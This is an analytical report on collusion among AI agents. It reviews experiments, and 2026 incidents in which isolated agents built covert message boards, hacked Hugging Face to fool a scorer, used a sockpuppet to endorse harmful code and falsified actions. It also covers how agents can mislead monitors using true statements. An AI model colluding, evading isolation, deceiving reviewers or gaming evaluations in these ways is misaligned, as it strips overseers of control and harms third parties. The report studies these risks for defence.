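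The main test gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with a group that had only a public one. It covered 19 models, with ten random seeds and two runs per seed.

| Instructions to the two agents | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooperative instructions | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's own reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

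Nakamura and colleagues describe the first row as a tendency to collude without prompting. The count alone is weak evidence for that. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to come out slightly ahead or behind, 11 or more of the 19 would come out ahead about 32% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. Two agents that can talk more may simply coordinate better. In one of their examples of an unprompted private message, an agent tells its partner which task it has chosen and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which most operators would welcome.

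The stronger finding is that agents' messages often do not match their actions. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless. A client that only read messages would raise false alarms and miss real cases. Calculating regret would be a better check, but it requires knowing the reward for every possible choice, and a client does not know these rewards for the decision to release a model.

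In the hospital task, colluding agents were also more successful when one of them controlled the shared resources. Some coalitions had instructions to benefit themselves without reducing the group's total reward. Those that included the resource controller did this, and overall performance stayed normal. The evaluation system in the five-supplier project has a similar position because everyone depends on its verdict, and good overall results would not show that it was honest.

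In the study, several agents also repeated the same lie about a colleague's availability. The other agents' belief in the lie rose roughly in proportion to the number of liars, but the final meeting schedule suffered less. Auditing the private channel and checking claims both significantly reduced collusion.

### Misleading with true statements

Checking claims helps against lies, but colluding agents can mislead without lying. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that spread a false belief by openly publishing only true statements. The method requires no hidden code, so defences against steganography do not apply.

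The colluding agents had explicit instructions to deceive. One drafted a misleading story from true social media posts about a news event. A second cut the story into fragments and chose their order. A third played the reader, rejected anything false and sent back drafts that were not convincing enough. Separate accounts then posted the fragments. In one case, the false belief was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. No post said this, but a model concluded it from posts about him patrolling near the building and confronting the attackers.

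The targets were 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, acting as neutral analysts. The commercial models accepted the false belief about 74% of the time, and the open-weight models 71%. Claude 4.5 Haiku accepted it least often, at 42%, and the older Claude 3 Haiku most often, at 92%. The models tested are mostly small or old, so the current rate may be lower.

Dividing the work made the deception more effective. In tests on the *Charlie Hebdo* posts, the full team succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 63.5% without the mock reader's criticism and 27% when a single agent did everything. The single agent's successes also show that some analysts will accept a false claim after much less effort than the full team made.

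Adding more analysts did not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues combined five analysts' conclusions by majority vote or through an AI judge that could also see the original posts, and both methods accepted the false belief more than half the time. If each of five analysts independently has a 70% chance of being misled, a majority will be misled about 84% of the time. Voting helps only when each analyst is more likely to be right than wrong, and these analysts had all read the same selected evidence.

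Suppose a new model passes 12 of 20 safety tests. The data, evaluation and security systems could each report four different passes and none of the failures. The client would then read 12 favourable results from three firms, and a fact-checker would find no errors in them. The client could guard against this by setting the list of tests in advance and requiring a result for each one, so that any omission is visible. This works for planned tests but not for unexpected findings, which a supplier can leave out without the client noticing.

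### Markets and games as stand-ins for research

The five studies differ in ways that matter for separate firms.

| Study | Models from different developers together | Prompt suggested collusion | Any agent reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Not in the main runs | No | Agents had no way to report |
| Keppo and colleagues | No | No, and one test forbade it | Agents had no way to report |
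| Zeng and Rudzicz | Yes, including colluding pairs | Yes, by offering a secret tool | Some admitted it when asked, others denied it |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Mostly one model per team | In some tests | Not measured |
| Hu and colleagues | Targets came from four developers, but were tested separately | Yes, with orders to deceive | Not measured |

The last column shows a serious gap, because Drexler's argument depends on defectors. None of the studies measured what happens when an agent can report a scheme to a human and gains by doing so. The nearest thing to defection in these experiments is refusing an invitation. The studies therefore show that agents will often join a scheme when nobody rewards them for exposing it, which is the easiest case for colluders.

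Colluding is also easier in a market than in a research project. A seller learns its profit after every period, and a price is a single number that both sellers can see and would like to raise. Research systems exchange datasets, programs and reports, and it is often unclear which version of a file would benefit both systems. The pair of patient sellers took about 195 periods to settle, which would be almost 49 years if each period were a model release and a firm made four a year, but about ten days if each were a file handover and the systems made 20 a day. Systems could therefore learn to collude over routine handovers much sooner than over release decisions, provided the handovers give them useful feedback.

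When checking happens late, the client may discover months after release that a model deletes files without permission, and by then the suppliers' systems may have been replaced. This makes it hard for the systems to learn from experience which schemes work, but it also weakens the threat of being caught, because a system rewarded on release gets its reward long before anyone finds the fault. Nakamura and colleagues left out memory and delayed outcomes to avoid confounding their measurements. In the other studies, the agents also learned the results quickly or did not need them.

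The games also give agents an unusually clear motive, because the agents know they are competing for points and are often told to win. A research system usually has a task to finish, and may not treat its supplier's fee as its own gain. GPT-4.1 changed its behaviour when the instruction to maximise was removed, which suggests that some systems would collude less without such a clear motive. But training could restore the motive if suppliers rewarded their systems for work that led to a release.

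The experiment on true statements probably applies best to automated research, because research reports consist of true statements that somebody has selected. It shows how well such collusion can work once it exists, but it is not evidence that systems from different firms would start colluding, since a single attacker controlled all the colluding agents.

None of these five studies used research tasks divided between organisations. The software tickets in *COLOSSEUM* resemble research work but belong to a single team, and the earlier exchange between a security provider and its customer involved two organisations but no research. Chu calls collusion among agents severely under-studied. Researchers could test for it directly by planting a fault in a small model and having one system hand the model to another for evaluation, giving each system its own instructions and logs. They could vary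 whether the two systems come from the same developer, whether both earn a fee on release or the evaluator earns one for each confirmed fault, and whether either can report the other to a person who will act on the report.

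## Incidents in which isolated agents coordinated

Three incidents between May and July 2026 give some evidence of how agents behave outside experiments when they could join a scheme, refuse it or expose it. In the largest, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found a way to communicate and together attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could read the agents' messages and private reasoning.

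### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. Perhaps 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks are unintentionally impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether an attacker can use a given weakness.

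All the agents installed software from the same internal store, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Agents looking for a way around an impossible task found traces of other agents there. On 8 July, one agent noticed that it could create folders in the store. Some hours later, it concluded that its own task was impossible, realised that other agents could read the folders' names, and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages through this covert channel. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

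The first request was very terse, yet other agents seemed to understand messages like it immediately. METR suggests that the agents shared the context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. They wrote in compressed English and nobody was filtering the store, so they did not need a secret code of the kind Dineen and colleagues studied. Their similarity helped them find and understand each other, which should be the hardest step for systems at separate firms.

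Agents discovered more than once that they could communicate through the store. A different board had appeared there about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about it. Agents had also been leaving each other messages there in June. OpenAI erased those messages when it reset the store on 6 July, but the reset left the route open. OpenAI restarted its experiments the next day, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again.

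OpenAI also had earlier warnings. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which reconstructs events from the company's own report, agents began using the store as a message board in May, and an internal team had noticed by 26 May. Monitoring detected suspicious activity again on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI held all the evidence but resumed its tests before anyone had connected it. In the five-supplier project, the same warnings might be split among five security teams that do not talk to each other.

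### A division of labour

The agents with impossible tasks tried to pass anyway, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that an AI scorer would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Most of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool the check. This correlated error gave hundreds of agents with different tasks the same aim.

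About ten hours after the board began, its founder gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent decided that too many agents were duplicating work and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newer agent.

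The agents also developed rules for managing things they shared. An agent could use a "hold" to ask others to wait, or a "veto" to block a proposal. In one case, an agent wanted to take over from another that had stopped responding. It looked up what others had done in the past, announced a countdown and went ahead when nobody objected. The agent it replaced later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and proceeded when none replied in time.

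Once agents had many partners, they had trouble recognising them, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. These signatures could prove that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was trustworthy or even an AI system, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. Colluders at separate firms would have the same difficulty recognising each other from the start. A security team that found such a board could probably have disrupted it by posting false holds and vetoes.

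### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own task, for example by disabling its target program with no way to restore it. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result "saves hundreds". The first agent apparently went through with the experiment.

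Many volunteers sacrificed less than it seems, because they had already seen their flag and so believed that the imaginary scorer would fail them whatever they did. Let p be an agent's own chance of passing, N the number of other agents that would benefit from the experiment, Δ the increase in each one's chance, and w the value the agent places on another's success relative to its own. If the experiment would eliminate the agent's own chance of passing, volunteering is worthwhile when wNΔ > p. With invented figures of p = 2%, N = 300 and Δ = 0.1 percentage points, w must exceed only about 0.07. If p were 50%, the agent would have to value another agent's success more than its own.

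At least one agent reasoned along these lines. It had invented a way to learn about the scorer that carried some risk for any agent that tried it. Shortly before submitting its own work, it estimated that the risk to its task outweighed the likely benefit, and removed what it had set up.

The theory of repeated games does not easily explain even a small concern for other agents. In the price-war model, firms cooperate because they expect to meet again. An agent whose run is about to end has no later round in which others could reward or punish it, so a selfish agent would contribute nothing. METR found a few explicit trades of favours but noticed no free-riding, and many agents passed on discoveries that could not help the agents sharing them. Removing future rewards, for example by restarting systems after each task, would probably have had little effect on these agents.

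Training may explain the coordination. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, though whether this caused the behaviour was outside the investigation's scope. If it did, the agents were applying a useful habit to partners that OpenAI had not approved. Other developers also want agents that work well in teams, so their systems might acquire the same habit even if they were developed independently. It is unclear whether agents with this habit would also collaborate with another company's agents.

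### Joining, refusing and reporting

The attack grew out of the search for the scorer. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked, and on 10 July one of them found working login details for the site exposed on the internet. Agents gained deeper access the next day, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part, although some may have participated only briefly.

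METR had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could give several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
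| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The researchers had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with their own problem, and concern for the group was a secondary motive. Much of that common interest would disappear if firms gave their systems different goals, unless every supplier's fee depended on the same release.

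Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and it could see "peers doing it". This agent treated the other participants as a reason to take part, whereas Drexler counts each extra participant as another possible defector.

One agent, however, decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third had found a way to send email from a hijacked system and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the third agent obeyed. The agent that cast the veto had the same name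 on the board as the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a stranger but not to breaking into a company.

The agents raised these objections only with other agents, never with a person. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents on the board, for agents that had thought of alerting humans. They found between three and six, none of which did. According to the AI system that analysed these cases, the agents mostly thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and none looked for one. Some treated the board as the proper authority. One agent that found a private key in some logs asked the other agents for urgent containment.

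This is the most direct evidence so far on whether agents report one another, and it is discouraging for a defence that relies on defectors. If each of 1,300 agents had independently had a 0.23% chance of reporting, there would have been about a 5% chance that none did, so the true rate was probably lower. Even at 0.23%, 100 independent systems would all stay silent 79% of the time, compared with 0.6% in the earlier example, where each had a 5% chance of reporting.

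But the agents were far from independent. Nearly all ran on one model and they read the same messages, so their silence may be little more than one observation about that model. They also had no obvious person to report to and no reason to expect a reward for reporting. A client could give every supplier's system a reporting address, instruct the system to use it, and test whether it does by staging a scheme. The incident shows that the agents did not look for such an address, but not how many would have used one if they had been given it.

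Collusion can also be exposed without a defector. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks, but they seldom reasoned about hiding from people, who could have understood much of what they wrote. A person watching the board might have seen the agents preparing the attack.

### How far the investigation can be trusted

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The period excluded the earlier message boards in training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators were not asked to explain how the behaviour had arisen, and they could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their data covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board,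 which is enough to establish the main events.

The researchers' reliance on AI analysis is a more serious limitation. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the researchers left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol then suggested that the first might have made the act sound too worrying, since other agents on the board had approved it.

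METR noticed no outright lies in this analysis but could not rule them out. The counts of refusals and of agents that considered reporting are therefore less certain than the number of messages, which came directly from the store. Some records were also unreliable, because agents had falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently all in small tests. The client in the five-supplier project could easily end up in the same position, with so much work that only an AI system can review it and a reviewer closely related to the system under review.

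### Whether another model would have done the same

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and about 5% ran on Sol. The investigators' search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol. If about 700 agents attacked, these figures imply that roughly 62% of the research model's agents on the board took part, compared with 29% of Sol's. The report does not make this comparison. Sol may have been more cautious, or a smaller share of its agents may still have been running when the attack began. Since both models came from OpenAI, even a real difference between them would be weak evidence about models from separate companies.

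*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested the first step of the incident with 70 agents based on a rival developer's model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents ran in separate environments on an offline network. In the run closest to the original incident, 35 agents lacked a key. All 35 read other agents' posts on a message board, and 11 posted requests for their key, the first 62 seconds after the run began. In runs with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring, so the higher rate does not show that the rule made agents post more.

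Models other than OpenAI's are therefore also ready to use an unplanned board. But the agents' configuration listed the board, so they hardly had to search for it, and asking for a missing key is a much smaller step than joining an attack. Every agent in these runs used the same model, so the experiment does not test whether agents from different developers would trust or help one another.

### Posts on a public wiki

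The board in July was inside OpenAI's network, so another company's agents could not have read it. An earlier set of messages was open to anyone. The site collusion.wiki, which publishes and analyses these messages, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade.

The agents were doing timed research tasks, usually with five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 40 minutes, then about a minute for each later question. It did not know the later questions in advance. But many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that could read the others' notes could prepare its answers during the break. The agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it.

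The agents found a way to write to the wiki, and on 24 May began posting links useful for their tasks. On 16 June they began messaging each other in large numbers, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. When the wiki's administrator started deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent saved a backup under a name beginning with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

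The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong but indirect. Many chose names that included the company's name, which anyone could have done. But 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, and OpenAI's web-reading tool usually opened the same pages within minutes. People using OpenAI's office network first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped the next day. According to collusion.wiki, this group was probably distinct from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The posts show what the agents shared but give little evidence of why, because the agents' private reasoning is not available.

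For separate firms, the wiki incident is in one way more worrying than the larger one, because any system with web access could have read the posts and any that could write to the site could have replied. Blocking all direct connections between two suppliers would not stop their systems from communicating this way. The agents on the wiki had an unusually strong reason to do so, though, because they were answering the same questions. Systems with different jobs would usually have less use for each other's notes. The data and evaluation systems are an exception, because an evaluation system that posted its test questions would give the data system this kind of advantage.

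### Two developers' models in one evaluation

The third incident involved models from different companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it in its *Incident Report*. In late July, AISI tested whether seven models could break into simulated computer networks, using 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two, both in a single run. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

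AISI had switched off the developers' usual filters against hacking. As the software developer Willison (2026) points out, it had also given the agents internet access on purpose, so they did not need to escape from anything. The separation between runs failed. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these.

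*When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of the institute's technical report by the company Chaos Labs, gives more detail. A Mythos 5 agent had exposed an access token, which works like a password, for one of its GitHub accounts. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared project there as a message board. In another run, Sol also recovered the token and used the account for its own purposes.

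This is the closest any of the three incidents comes to cooperation between different developers' models. Neither the institute's public report nor Chaos Labs describes Sol and Mythos 5 exchanging messages. Sol used something that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public, as it might have used a password that someone had carelessly exposed. Still, Sol was able to build on the Mythos 5 agent's unauthorised work, even though the two models came from competing companies and had made no agreement. They also had the same operator and the same challenge, so they shared an aim that separate suppliers might not share.

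In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent acted alone but posed as more than one person. It was trying to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, and used a second account to endorse its own work. It timed the endorsement to look independent, then publicly thanked the second account for verifying the code. A human reviewer refused the change. A client that counts favourable reviews needs to know who controls each reviewer, because one system can make it look as if several agree.

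AISI then investigated whether other models would behave the same way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the harmful code and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let a model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

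Six of the seven models in this test, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 continued in every sample even after the researchers added 16 pieces of evidence, and in 3 of 25 samples when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

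Each model in these tests acted alone, so no collusion took place. But the tests are still relevant to whether a supplier's system would refuse to join a scheme. What a system says when asked if it would object seems to be a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task, just as ChatGPT's answer about cartels was a poor guide to the prices GPT-4 set. Buying from a different developer might not help, since models from both companies behaved this way.

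### Failed isolation and untested diversity

The Hugging Face incident met nearly all of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. The agents were similar and had a common aim. Once the board existed, they could communicate freely, see what others were doing and interact for days. Only their number should have made collusion harder. Drexler had acknowledged that copies might collude, so the incident does little to test his argument about dissimilar systems with opposed roles.

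The case against relying on isolation is much stronger. Having more agents makes it more likely that one will report a scheme, but also that one will find a way to communicate. If each agent has only a 0.1% chance of noticing a gap in the barriers, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents searching independently will notice it is over 99.99%. That agent can then leave a message where others are likely to look, since similar agents tend to look in the same places. On the July board, two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes within about five hours.

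Using separate firms would close the gap that the July agents used, because the firms' systems would not install software from one company's internal store. The systems could still exchange messages through public websites and code-sharing platforms, as agents did in the other two incidents. Drexler's advice to connect systems sparsely would therefore have to cover everything a supplier's system can write to, including sites unrelated to the project. A client could ask each supplier to let its system read only saved copies of web pages and to block all other outgoing traffic, but it would have to trust the supplier to enforce this. A supplier could also be mistaken about its system's access, as OpenAI was when it wrongly believed that the agents on the wiki could only read.

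## How separate the organisations that automate AI research are

Separate firms don't share an internal software store like the one through which OpenAI's agents came into contact, but they buy models, data, computing and evaluations from one another and from the same outside companies. The protection the client gets from hiring five firms therefore depends partly on what those firms buy.

### A few model providers

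Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks what US businesses pay for AI. In September 2026, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 43.8% of the businesses it tracks paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 55.9% paid for some kind of AI. The first two figures add up to 84.4%, which is 28.5 points more than the third, so at least 28.5% of the businesses paid both companies, or about half of those that paid for any AI. In January the overlap was 16%, according to Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month*.

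If a client picked two suppliers at random from the firms that pay for AI, both would be Anthropic customers about 61% of the time. They might use Anthropic's models for different jobs, or mainly use another company's models. But a supplier that pays several AI developers can switch models between tasks without telling the client.

Estimates of each developer's share of spending differ widely. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, put it at 27%.

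A supplier can avoid both developers by running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Traffic was measured in tokens. The share for American business as a whole could be higher, because OpenRouter has no record of firms running downloaded models on their own machines, or lower, because a forwarding service probably attracts customers who shop around. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* suggests that growth in the use of Chinese models may be overrated, and that their use may remain limited to the most AI-intensive firms. Those firms would include AI research suppliers.

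Suppliers that weigh the same prices and test scores may also well choose the same model without consulting each other. According to Uren, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A letter from two committee chairmen lists competitive ability, lower cost and easier customisation as reasons why US firms choose Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

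### One base model under several names

The coding tool Cursor has ties to several AI developers. Its maker, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor was also a large buyer of Anthropic's models. In 2025 it and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August 2026. Cursor has also taken part in training Grok.

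If the code supplier used Composer 2 and the evaluation supplier used Kimi, the client would see two brands from two countries and might not realise that both systems shared a base model. This link may not last, because Cursor has told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese models. The purchase also made an outside company that helped to train Grok part of the company that owns Grok. A client that chose its suppliers for their separate ownership would have to keep checking who owned them.

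Training on a rival's outputs creates a link that is harder to trace. In April 2026, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar cited concern that Chinese companies were distilling American models without permission (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). Their November report said federal investigations had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Developers who do this have reason to hide it, so outsiders can't tell how much of a given Chinese model comes from an American one. A client that paired an American evaluator with a Chinese data system for diversity might get less diversity than it expected.

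The chairmen also objected to American data-labelling companies selling training data to Chinese developers. If the same companies supply American laboratories, models that don't share a base model may still have learned from examples written by the same people following the same instructions.

Ordinary security checks do not reveal any of this. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and that it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but does not reveal a trait that the model picked up in training or the teacher it came from.

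### Shared hosts and evaluators

Two suppliers may also keep their code on GitHub, download models from Hugging Face and rent servers from the same cloud company. These shared services give the systems places to leave messages, as agents did on GitHub during the UK institute's tests, though they do not make the systems more alike. A break-in at one service can also give access to others. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

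One advantage of shared hosts for the client is that they may see activity that no single supplier can. A cloud company could notice two customers' machines contacting each other even if it could not read what they sent, but it would need a reason to look and permission to tell the client.

Evaluators depend on developers in a different way. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But AI companies have given it free access to their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it used one of the two models involved to do most of the reading. An evaluator can therefore have independent funding and staff but still rely on the developer's model for its analysis. Using a rival's model would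 help, but only if the developer allowed a competitor's system to process its confidential records.

### Counting the independent models

The effective number of models summarises how far suppliers share models. It is 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of suppliers that use model i. It equals the number of suppliers when each has its own model, and 1 when they all share one. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

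Suppose three of the five suppliers build on model A, one on model B and one on model C. The sum of the squared shares is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, so the effective number is 1/0.44, or about 2.3. The table compares this split with others. Its last column uses the earlier invented figures, in which each system has an 80% chance of joining a scheme that needs all five, and systems on the same model always make the same choice.

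| Suppliers on each model | Effective number | Pairs on the same model, out of 10 | Chance that all five join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 51% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 2.3 | 3 | 51% |
| 4, 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 64% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 80% |

The second and third rows have different effective numbers but the same chance of a successful scheme. When one refusal is enough to expose the scheme, that chance depends only on the number of different models. If the client releases the model whenever most suppliers approve, the three suppliers on model A can decide the outcome by themselves. The effective number for that decision is 1, although the index still gives 2.3.

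The index also doesn't reflect which suppliers share a model. A scheme to pass a faulty model may need only the data and evaluation systems. If the client assigned models at random in the 3, 1, 1 case, those two systems would run on the same model 30% of the time. Their scheme would have an 80% chance of going ahead if they ran on the same model, compared with 64% if they ran on different ones. A client that could change only one supplier's model should choose one of those two suppliers.

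Models A, B and C may be alike, as models that share training origins often are. One way to allow for this is to give each pair of models a similarity s between 0 and 1, and to replace the sum with Σpᵢpⱼsᵢⱼ over all pairs, counting each model as fully similar to itself. With an invented similarity of 0.5 between every two different models, the sum in the example would rise to 0.72 and the effective number would fall to about 1.4. A real similarity figure would depend on the behaviour the client cares about.

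The index is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts base models, and two systems on the same model can have different instructions, records and tools. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to do what hundreds of others did. The client could measure these differences by testing the finished systems instead.

The spending surveys differ too much to give a useful effective number for the market. If OpenAI had 56% of spending, the effective number could not exceed 1/0.56², or about 3.2, however many small developers shared the rest. At 27%, the maximum would be nearly 14.

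### Where automated AI research happens

The client in the five-supplier project buys each part of its research from outside, but the leading laboratories seem to do most of theirs themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that "most research happens within the frontier labs" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He gave this as the reason outsiders find it hard to judge how fast AI is progressing.

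Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. Claude also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are added, and another copy of Claude judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. One family of models therefore does part of the work of the code, security and evaluation suppliers. People still choose the goals and review some of the results.

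Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers wrote the code with those bugs, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes, which matters more now that Claude writes most of the code.

Claude also does research on oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Agents like these would be well placed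 to weaken a method of supervision. The agents in this experiment all came from one model family and were meant to communicate with each other.

Human researchers remain in control at Anthropic, but METR's November assessment found "some signs" that fully autonomous work will matter more soon, as The Indian Express reported. The company's recent speed-up came from internal models that it had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) states that one of them, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. An outside supplier could not have rented Model 2, so a laboratory that bought its research from one would often get a weaker system.

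Laboratories also keep the work in-house to protect their secrets. McCandlish said that Anthropic had withheld details of what drives its progress because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A company with that concern is unlikely to send its training code to four or five contractors. Laboratories do outsource some tasks, including data labelling and evaluation, but they still run the overall project.

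### What a single laboratory can see

The best argument for doing research in one laboratory is that an investigator can combine all the evidence. The laboratory holds both sides of every exchange between its systems, as well as their saved states and training data. It can also stop every system at once.

One company can give outsiders access to all of this with a single agreement. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigators who could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave METR internal surveys, records of spending on AI agents, documents on autonomous research and about 15 interviews for its November assessment.

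Access is harder to secure when a study covers several companies. METR is one of the few bodies to have looked inside several rivals, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw without the public knowing, and could remove confidential information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It studied what agents might do inside each firm, not what passes between firms.

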